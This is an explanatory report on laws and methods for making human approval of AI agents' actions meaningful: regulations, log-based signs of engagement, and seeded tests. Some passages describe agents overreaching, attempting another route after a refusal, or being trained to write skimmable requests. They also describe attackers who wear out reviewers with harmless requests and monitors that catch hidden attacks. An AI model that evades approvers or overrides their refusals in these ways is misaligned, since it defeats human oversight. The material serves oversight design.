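The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" and mentions systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers. The ban on emotion recognition therefore does not stop a company from using a camera to detect that an engineer approving database changes is falling asleep.

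The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* rule out AI devices that measure employees' boredom, or their anxiety through stress levels, unless stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as when operating dangerous machines or handling dangerous chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess the employee's performance.

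The safety exception covers only life and health. The guidelines specifically exclude protecting property against theft or fraud, so a company could not use the exception to justify measuring a finance manager's boredom. A hospital would have a better argument if a pharmacist's lapse could kill a patient, but it would still have to show that no less intrusive method would work.

The distinction between fatigue and emotion complicates efforts to prevent missed requests. Boredom and mind wandering are among the main explanations for why people miss rare signals, and a well-rested approver can suffer from both. The states may also be hard to separate in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that tiredness produces facial expressions that can be mistaken for emotions, so a camera system sold as a fatigue detector might react to a bored face.

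Tracking where someone looks seems to be allowed. The guidelines permit a university to track students' eyes during an online exam, provided the system does not infer emotions. By the same reasoning, an employer could check whether an approver looked at the account line. Recording when a person clicked should also fall outside the ban, because a time stamp does not reveal an emotion.

The Commission calls its interpretations non-binding in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) and leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Data protection law still applies to any such monitoring. Because the Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, an AI system that scored approvers' attention could eventually need a human overseer too.

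### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the law permits it or the person explicitly consents, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

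Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply if a person takes part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, so regulators have reason to check whether the reviewer contributes to the decision. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

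In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. Schufa argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

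A high rate of agreement with a machine is weak evidence by itself, for the same reason that the 99% approval rate in the first section is. A court would also need to know what happened when the machine was wrong.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found too little evidence that this review was more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. A company in that position has to be able to prove that its reviewers are competent.

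The Dutch Data Protection Authority has since tried to turn these principles into practical advice. Its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on earlier guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*, the draft distinguished substantive from symbolic oversight and had chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance.

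The final version appeared in July 2025. Under it, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A loan officer who reads only the score and the data behind it would fail this test of attention, however long they took. The finance manager who relied on the agent's note about Northgate's bank details would fail a similar test.

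### Britain's more permissive rules

The United Kingdom changed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The change replaced a general ban, which had narrow exceptions, with a more permissive system that relies on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. This could reduce the number of token reviewers, because companies now have less to gain from claiming that a person made the decision.

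Under the new law, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of Britain's Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The general rules use the same phrase, but neither part defines "meaningful".

That leaves much of the work to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, which published draft updated guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations put meaningful involvement into practice inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a person must take an active and genuine part in recruitment decisions, with the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Under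 that reading, an appeal after a rejection would not make the original decision a human one.

### California's two definitions of a human decision

California has a more exact definition. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover significant decisions about people in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business falls outside these rules if a person is involved in the decision, but the person has to meet three conditions:

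- They know how to interpret and use the technology's output.
- They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These regulations do not cover supplier payments, but their definition can still be applied to the approvers in the first section. The new accounts clerk would fail the first condition for lack of knowledge. The treasurer who approved the payment during a phone call would fail the second, and a manager with no power to hold up a payment would fail the third. The engineer in the seventeenth hour of a shift would meet every condition, because the definition does not mention fitness for duty.

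The regulations have the same weakness as the GDPR. A business can avoid duties such as telling people about the technology and letting them opt out by claiming that a human was involved, so it has an incentive to describe a quick click as analysis.

Another California law, Senate Bill 1120, has governed health insurers' use of AI since January 2025. It forbids insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide what is medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

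This is much more specific than the promise in the Cigna litigation that a medical director would decide. Someone who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file has not considered 50 medical histories. But the law does not say how long considering a history should take. The statute it amended sets a maximum time for insurers to reach a decision, but no minimum.

### Guidance written for AI agents

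Laws on automated decisions mostly assume that a machine makes a recommendation and a person acts on it. An agent, however, acts by itself unless someone stops it. Governments have so far addressed human approval of agents' actions mainly through voluntary guidance.

Singapore's 2026 framework is the most direct. Bengio and colleagues quote its advice to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". The framework notes that people are prone to alert fatigue and automation bias. It advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, train overseers to recognise common agent failures, and regularly audit whether the oversight works. An audit could include seeded tests, but the framework sets no detection rate for approvers to reach.

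Other Asian guidance puts more emphasis on stopping an agent than on approving its actions. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report warnings from Singapore's cybersecurity agency and a Chinese standards committee that attackers could exploit overseers' cognitive limits. Turan simulated such an attack, in which harmless requests wore out a reviewer before a malicious one arrived.

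Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would reduce the number of requests, but a clean record is good evidence of reliability only if someone would have noticed failures. If approvers have been approving requests by reflex, the logs may list an agent's harmful actions as approved work.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Organisations that follow it should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and for keeping operators proficient, but they decide what those processes involve. In early 2026, NIST sought comments on the security of AI agents. In response, Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, while Microsoft argued that people should review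 only the actions with greater impact or uncertainty.

European standards bodies have been drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the AI Act. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. If the Commission formally accepts the finished standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The standard could therefore matter more in practice than the brief wording of Article 14. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has produced its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

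### Requirements compared

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Attention | Comprehension | Competence and authority | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | Ability to monitor; awareness of automation bias | Understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Both required, with training and support | None |
| GDPR, Article 22, with guidelines | In force | Consider all relevant data | Implied by competence | Both expected | None |
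| UK data protection law | In force; new guidance published as a draft | "Meaningful" involvement, undefined | Not specified | Not specified in the statute | None |
| California privacy regulations | Existing users must comply by January 2027 | Review and analyse the output and other relevant information | Know how to interpret and use the output | Authority required | None |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | In force | Review and consider the patient's history and circumstances | Implied by competence | Licence and clinical competence required | None |
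| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Audit whether oversight works | Short, clear requests | Training recommended | None |
| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Document how operators stay proficient | None |

None of these texts sets a maximum number of requests per hour, a minimum review time or a rest period for approvers. Most call, in principle, for more than a person's presence, but their wording is so general that a regulator would have to argue case by case about what counted as review.

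Lawmakers have set exact limits for other work, such as the 100-slide maximum for cytotechnologists and the duty limits for air traffic controllers, but those jobs are fairly uniform. A minimum review time that suited a change to a live database would be far too long for a $12 refund, and an approver could satisfy it by waiting without reading.

Rest is easier to regulate across different kinds of work, and general employment law in Europe already regulates it. The EU's Working Time Directive entitles most workers to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and limits the average week to 48 hours, though some countries let workers agree to exceed the weekly limit. The directive also allows exemptions for managing executives and others who control their own hours, which could include the finance manager. US federal law sets no general limit on the hours an adult can work in an office.

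The directive offers less protection to an engineer who approves requests from home at night. Under a 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice, on-call time counts entirely as working time only if the constraints on workers very significantly limit how they can use that time. An engineer who has an hour to respond and seldom gets a request may therefore be legally at rest while on call.

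## How to tell from logs whether an approver engaged

Most of these laws call for a person to review a decision, not just be present for it. An organisation that has to prove this will probably start with its logs, which record what each approver did on the screen. Logs can sometimes prove that an approver did not read a request, but they can rarely prove that the approver read it, and they are even weaker evidence that the approver understood it.

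### What a log can hold

Hospital software already records much of the data that would be useful for judging whether an approver engaged. For each alert, the Epic health record system stores when it appeared, what triggered it, when the clinician responded, what the clinician did next, any reason for overriding it and any linked orders, according to *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*. Software for approval requests could also record scrolling, the documents an approver opens and the questions they ask.

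| Log entry | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | A very short time rules out a full reading | After a long time, the approver may just be back from lunch |
| Scrolling | The approver never displayed the end of the request | People can scroll past text without reading it, and a short request needs no scrolling |
| Opened evidence | The approver opened the signed contract | They may not have compared it with the request |
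| Questions | The approver asked something before deciding | "Is this safe?" only invites the agent to vouch for itself |
| Edits | The approver changed the action | The change may have nothing to do with the fault |
| Refusals | The approver stopped the action at that moment | The action may have been acceptable, or may go through later |
| Time of day | The approver answered at 3 a.m. | The time does not show how long they had slept |
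| Requests since the last break | The approver answered 60 requests without a long gap | They may have spent an earlier gap on other work |

Scrolling data is most useful when it shows that the approver didn't scroll. Citigroup's warning box showed only 18 of its 711 warnings without scrolling, so a log showing no scrolling would have proved that the trader never saw the other 693. Edits are less informative, since some of the doctors who checked drafted replies to patients edited a draft but left the error in.

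An approver may refuse an action and later approve it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors who dropped an order after an alert later prescribed the same thing, so the researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. An approval log similarly needs to link each refused action to later requests for the same action.

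The log may also record the wrong person. On the London ward rounds that Bell and colleagues watched, the senior doctor usually made the decision, but the log would have recorded the junior doctor who closed the alert.

### Seventy-five seconds for 300 words

The simplest test of a log is whether the approver had time to read the request. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At about 240 words a minute, a 300-word request takes

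300 ÷ 240 = 1.25 minutes, or 75 seconds.

Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so most would need between 60 and 103 seconds to read a 300-word request. An approver who clicked "approve" after 4 seconds would have had to read 4,500 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review concluding that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed the request would take 18 seconds, so an approval after 4 seconds rules out a full reading.

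An approval after 75 seconds does not prove that the approver read anything, because they may have spent 70 of those seconds on a phone call.

Someone who approves a request in 4 seconds may still have read the important line. A person reading at average speed can read about 16 words in that time. If every payment request has the same layout, a manager who looks straight at the account line can read it in two or three seconds. An approver may also have already read the request in an email notification, and the logged time would leave out that reading.

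The Northgate request contains fewer than 40 words, so a manager could read it in under ten seconds. The check that matters, phoning the supplier on the number in the signed contract, would take minutes. A manager who spent ten seconds on the request would pass a reading-time test without having made that call.

Brysbaert's averages also come from ordinary prose. Shell code probably takes longer to read per word, and people reading English as a second language read more slowly. A single minimum time for all approvers would be too short for some requests, and if an employer set it near the average, it would flag some people unfairly.

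### Hospital alerts that close in three seconds

*Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced dwell time as a way to evaluate hospital alerts. The median dwell time was 8 seconds and the longest was 4,913 seconds (nearly 82 minutes), far longer than anyone needs to read an alert.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, excluding any that stayed open for more than ten minutes. Clinicians closed 67% of alerts about inpatients and 39% of those about outpatients in under three seconds.

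Some of these alerts were short enough to read in three seconds. "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses" takes about two seconds to read, while a 17-word warning against giving a contrast dye to patients with poor kidney function takes about four. Someone who closed either alert after three seconds could have read all of the first but probably not all of the second, so a useful threshold has to depend on the length of the message.

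Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on alerts about patient safety and 2.6 seconds on other alerts. They also took longer when they had to type a reason or choose one from a menu. For inpatients, the median was 7.1 seconds when a reason was required and 2.2 seconds when clinicians could accept the alert with a click. Elias and colleagues suggest that extra steps may make people think longer about critical alerts. But part of the extra time, about five seconds, is spent entering the reason, and an organisation could easily mistake it for reading.

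When Duke introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, the median dwell time was 10 seconds for two months, then fell to 6. Clinicians may have learned where to look or stopped reading. Elias and colleagues could not test whether longer dwell times led to better care.

Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared dwell time with correct answers in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 prescriptions in hospital software, where 10%, 50% or 80% of the prescriptions triggered alerts. Everyone then entered the same 20 prescriptions and received the same ten alerts.

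| Share of earlier prescriptions with alerts | Median dwell time | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts answered faster but were right about as often. Dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct. The students did much better when they should have continued the prescription than when they should have cancelled it, and cancelling is the response an approver most needs to get right.

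The students had little medical knowledge and the researchers had told them to work quickly, so a trained approver might make better use of extra time. Still, a fall in dwell time alone does not show that review has got worse. The improved display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested also helped people find an agent's errors faster, without changing how many they found.

### From the alert to the patient's record

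A log showing that an approver opened the evidence behind a request is a better sign of engagement than one showing only that they viewed the request. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, looked for this sign in the access logs of 75 primary care providers in Massachusetts. The providers had received inbox messages about older patients who had just left hospital with new or risky medicines. The messages contained little information, so a provider who wanted to know more had to open the patient's record.

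In 208 of 616 cases (34%), the provider went straight from the message to that patient's record. In the other 408, the provider kept the message open for a median of 15 seconds, then moved on to another message or patient, or did nothing more in the system for five minutes.

Providers went straight to the record after 55% of messages that recommended a change of medicine, 47% of those that recommended a test and 28% of those that only gave information. If approvers seldom open the evidence, the content of the requests may therefore be part of the reason.

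A five-minute window also missed providers who acted later. Amroze and colleagues next counted anything the provider did in the patient's record by the end of the following day, and included messages that a colleague had opened first. On that measure, providers acted on 538 of 799 messages (67%).

The longer window overcounts follow-up because it includes any viewing of the record, for any reason. Providers viewed or ordered medicines for that patient in only 19% of cases, and laboratory tests in 23%. Depending on the window and the definition of follow-up, the same logs could support a claim that providers followed up a fifth of the messages or two-thirds of them. Neither figure includes phone calls to the patient, which do not appear in the record. An organisation should choose its definition before it looks at the results.

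The logs were also hard to interpret. Many of their codes had no documentation, so a doctor performed actions on invented patients while a data manager checked which codes appeared. The team also had to reconstruct the inbox from a year of earlier messages to find out how full it had been when a message arrived. Approval software could avoid this reconstruction by saving a copy of what the approver saw at the time.

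### Code that looked fine

For *Looks Fine to Me*, researchers planted errors in an agent's work and recorded almost everything its supervisors did. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two others, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the remaining two. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

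The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%).

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Confidence in the first round, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the second round, out of 5 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
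| Self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.49 |

Time on the task and pauses in typing separated the two groups more clearly than typing speed, number of deletions or cursor speed. A system that treated clicks and keystrokes as signs of engagement would have missed the difference, because careful checking seems to involve long periods of reading and thinking.

These figures probably overstate how much more time careful people spent checking. The 10.8 minutes include time spent fixing the defect, and some of the pauses may have been waits while the agent rewrote the code. An approver who only has to click "refuse" would leave less evidence of checking in the logs.

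Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting missed defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Gaze and heart measures were unreliable too. In data from eye-tracking smart glasses, participants who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often on average, but this difference did not hold among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another. Heart and breathing data from a watch did not distinguish fixed from missed defects. The researchers averaged these signals over whole tasks, so the results do not rule out a narrower use of eye tracking, such as checking whether a manager ever looked at the account line.

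Self-rated thoroughness was informative only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The 16 people with one success and one miss rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. A person who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more careful than someone who gave low ones. The same may be true of dwell time, which would be a reason to compare an approver's times with their own usual times rather than with a colleague's.

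### Checks that could not find the defect

The researchers also traced where each review went wrong. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required one. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in 5 of those they did not recognise what the evidence on the screen meant.

A log of "tests run" does not distinguish tests that would expose a mistake from tests that might miss it. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, because the balance would not have been zero.

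After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, partly because they chose better checks and understood the results better. The share of tasks with an extra check stayed at about 92%, so an employer who counted checks would have missed the improvement.

A visible failure may also improve attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

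The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, which ranged from 8% of participants' attempts fixing the defect in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. Overall, people did about as well before encountering a visible failure as after.

### Patterns across many requests

A single approval rarely leaves enough evidence to judge, but hundreds of them may form a pattern. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several patterns that could warn of weakening review:

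- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Review time does not rise when the agent's actions become more complex.
- The approver disagrees with the agent less over time, or less as complexity rises.
- The approver does not ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- The agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as the approver shows more signs of fatigue.

An average review time can hide whether an approver spends longer on complex requests. Suppose two finance managers each average 20 seconds a request. One spends 8 seconds on a routine payment and 32 on a change to a supplier's bank details, while the other spends 20 on each. The first seems to be adjusting to the request, while the second may be working at a fixed pace. However, complex requests are often longer, so even someone who skims every request will take more time over the complex ones. A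 fair comparison would use requests of similar length.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the logs for a last pattern, in which training rewards the agent for writing messages that are easy to skim. This happens when developers train the agent on the approvals it receives and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim.

They proposed these patterns without testing them, and each has an innocent explanation. An approver may refuse fewer actions because the agent has improved, or ask fewer questions because they have learned the job. Checking for these patterns would have wrongly flagged the English breast-screening experts, who sped up during a session without missing more cancers.

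There is also no accepted threshold. Hospital researchers have studied alert fatigue for years, but Ray and Wilson (2026) found that the criteria for identifying it are still poorly defined.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. For example, a finance manager might have to look up the country of the supplier's bank in the signed contract and enter it before the software shows the account on the invoice. Unlike a time stamp, a correct entry would be evidence that the manager had found the right information.

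### Weapons that exist only on the screen

A seeded test avoids much of this guesswork because the organisation knows the right answer. Many airports test baggage screeners this way with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. A screener who does not react in time gets a message about the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

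A payments office could put a harmless copy of the Northgate forgery into a manager's queue in the same way.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on such tests predicts success with real threats. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those who detected more projected images also did better in these tests, which supports using the images to compare screeners.

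However, screeners detected a larger share of projected images than of real items, so a screener who scores 90% will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons.

One likely reason is that some projected images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. Approvers could do the same if every seeded invoice had a round amount or came from an unfamiliar supplier.

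Screeners may also come to recognise the images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average detection rate rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. An organisation with a small set of seeded requests would have to replace them much faster.

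The airport data could not provide a false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. An organisation that tests approvers would have to measure that rate separately, by checking how many of the approvers' other refusals were mistaken.

### Keeping a seeded test harmless

If the approver misses a seeded test, the software has to stop the action anyway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises running such tests in a contained environment, because a failed check that alters a live system is an incident. It also recommends checking that the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, that a refusal blocks every route to the action, and that a changed action needs a new approval. The refusal check would catch an agent that responds to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing.

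Side effects need as much care as the action itself. If a manager approves the copy of the Northgate request, no money should move, but the software must also delete the supplier record, because otherwise the next invoice from the fictitious company would need no approval. In a hospital, a seeded drug order should never appear in a real patient's record, where a nurse might act on it before anyone removes it.

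### How many seeded tests are enough

A person can pass a short test by luck or fail it through bad luck. If d is the approver's true detection rate, the probability of catching at least k of n seeded requests is

P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × dⁱ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests from n.

Suppose the pass mark is 9 out of 10. An approver who detects 90% of bad requests catches all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 and exactly nine with probability 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.387. Together these make 0.736, so this good approver would fail about one time in four. A longer test with a lower pass mark does better:

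| True detection rate | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 99% |
| 70% | 15% | 42% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |

A pass mark of 15 out of 20 admits almost every approver who detects 90% and almost none who detect 50%, but it doesn't reliably sort those in between. An approver who detects 70% has a 42% chance of passing, and might pass in March and fail in June with the same detection rate.

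Telling apart people of similar ability takes many more tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication and took about 100 images per screener in the earlier years. They strongly recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. As screeners improved, their scores bunched near the top, so separating them took more images.

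If 2% of requests are seeded tests, a finance manager who answers 40 requests a day would see 20 tests in 25 working days, but would need more than a year to see 214. An engineer who approves five production changes a day would need 200 working days to see 20. Most organisations could therefore use seeded tests to find approvers who miss a large share of bad requests, but few would have enough results to rank their staff.

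Testing a group is easier than testing one approver. If each of 100 approvers gets one seeded request, the organisation can estimate the group's detection rate to within about ten percentage points, though it learns almost nothing about any one of them. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used this design.

The formula assumes that seeded requests are equally hard to catch, but detection rates vary widely between kinds of request, as they did between the programming tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*. A manager who catches 20 out of 20 duplicate payments may still miss forged bank details.

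### When approvers know they are being measured

Seeded tests make bad requests more common, which changes what approvers expect. If 10 of 1,000 real requests are bad, adding 20 seeded ones raises the share of bad requests from 1% to about 3%. Because people find common targets more easily than rare ones, approvers may catch a larger share of bad requests while the tests continue. This is a benefit if testing is permanent, but results from a test that runs one week a year may not reflect how approvers perform the rest of the year.

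The timing of feedback could also distort the result. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a brief improvement after a visible failure. If that effect is real, an approver who has just learned of a miss will be unusually alert for the next request, and testing them again then would overstate how well they normally do.

Feedback can also mislead approvers when there was no test. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who suspects a bag and learns that it contains no projected image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A finance manager who refuses a suspicious invoice and then reads "this was not a test" might go back and approve it. The message should tell the manager to treat the request as real.

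Approvers can also learn to satisfy a measure without reviewing the request. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If an employer requires 75 seconds of dwell time, some approvers will open a request and wait. If it counts opened contracts, some will open the contract and close it unread. The log would then look better, but the organisation would lose whatever information the measure had provided about engagement.

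Seeded tests are harder to game because the approver has to give the right answer, but colleagues can warn each other when they spot one, and penalties make this more tempting. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a minimum. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or retraining. These give approvers less reason to cheat than penalties do, and do less harm to someone who failed by chance.

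There is also a case against collecting the data at all, because monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that an employer could later use the records to evaluate performance. An approver who expects this may refuse too few actions, to keep review times short, or too many, to avoid missing a test. The objection is strongest against cameras and heart monitors, which intrude the most and did little to identify missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. It applies less to seeded tests, which need only the approver's answers.

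Some records protect approvers by showing that their job is impossible. A manager who receives sixty 300-word requests an hour, for example, would need 75 minutes to read them all. The count of requests is enough to prove this, without data on how the manager spends each second. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim was damaging for a similar reason.

Buser and colleagues do not think projected images can replace covert tests, because the images test only the person at the X-ray screen. Covert tests can also cover bag searches and pat-downs. A payments office could run a covert test by having someone email a forged invoice to the agent. This would test whether the agent detects the foreign account, whether the approval request displays it clearly, and whether the manager refuses.

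## What a standard for approvers could require

An organisation can learn from seeded tests that its approvers miss bad requests, but not what to change. The table lists eleven requirements that a standard could include, and the evidence for them is uneven. "Direct" evidence comes from people judging the actions or work of AI agents. Evidence "by analogy" comes from a related task, such as reading mammograms. "Neither" means that the case for the requirement rests on argument alone.

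| Requirement | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better chosen requests | Direct, but mixed | People with fewer requests did not refuse more of the bad ones |
| Cap on requests and time at the task | By analogy | No study supports a particular number |
| Minimum rest | By analogy | Nobody has compared rested and tired approvers |
| Competence in the subject | By analogy | Experts still follow much wrong advice |
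| Evidence independent of the agent | Direct | One small experiment, with half the requests bad |
| Prediction before approving | By analogy, mixed | May cost correct answers when the machine is right |
| Written reason for approving | Neither | Approvers can paste the same sentence every time |
| Refusing as easy as approving | By analogy | The evidence comes from low-stakes work |
| No penalty for refusing | Neither | Hard to enforce |
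| Second approver | By analogy, mixed | Each may rely on the other |
| Periodic testing | Direct for measuring, mixed for improving | Few approvers see enough tests for an individual score |

### Fewer requests, and which ones to keep

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, and doctors in New York accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them. Both results suggest that needless requests weaken scrutiny of the rest. But Yan found that the share of overreaching actions people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower when standing rules reduced the number of requests than when people decided on every action. Participants in the group with standing rules personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

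A better reason to cut requests is that people who get too many stop answering them. Zhong and colleagues describe users who let an agent run without asking for approval because they would otherwise get hundreds of prompts in a session. Fewer requests might persuade such users to keep the approval step, even if their decisions don't improve.

Choosing which requests to keep is harder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a monitor that records what an agent does, compares the effect of each proposed action with the user's instructions, and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The researchers ran two agents on tasks containing hidden attacks. Without the monitor, an unauthorised action went ahead in 110 of 240 runs. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, an unauthorised action went ahead in 13 runs, and the agents completed 206 of 240 legitimate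 tasks, down from 214.

The researchers suggest sending the unknowns to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. People would then review only the cases that software cannot settle, though the researchers have not tested this. The approach also depends on good records. When the monitor received only part of the agent's activity, blocking unknowns cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. If unknowns were sent to a person instead of blocked, an approver in an office with incomplete records would receive many of these cases.

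### A cap, with a staffing example

No study of approvers shows how many requests a person can safely answer in a day. A daily cap is still useful because it makes an organisation work out how many approvers it needs.

Suppose approvers work for two hours and then take thirty minutes off, as British air traffic controllers do. An eight-hour shift has room for three such cycles and a final half-hour of work:

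3 × 120 + 30 = 390 working minutes.

If a careful review takes three minutes, an approver with 390 minutes of review time a day can answer at most 130 requests. An organisation whose agents send 400 requests a day therefore needs four approvers (400 ÷ 130 = 3.08, rounded up).

The number of approvers needed depends heavily on the assumed three minutes per request. Three approvers have 1,170 minutes between them, or just under 2 minutes 56 seconds per request, so a manager could employ one fewer approver by assuming that each review takes five seconds less. At 33 seconds per request, the median time with the best display in the experiment described below, one person could answer all 400 in under four hours. An organisation should therefore time careful reviews of its own requests before calculating how many approvers it needs.

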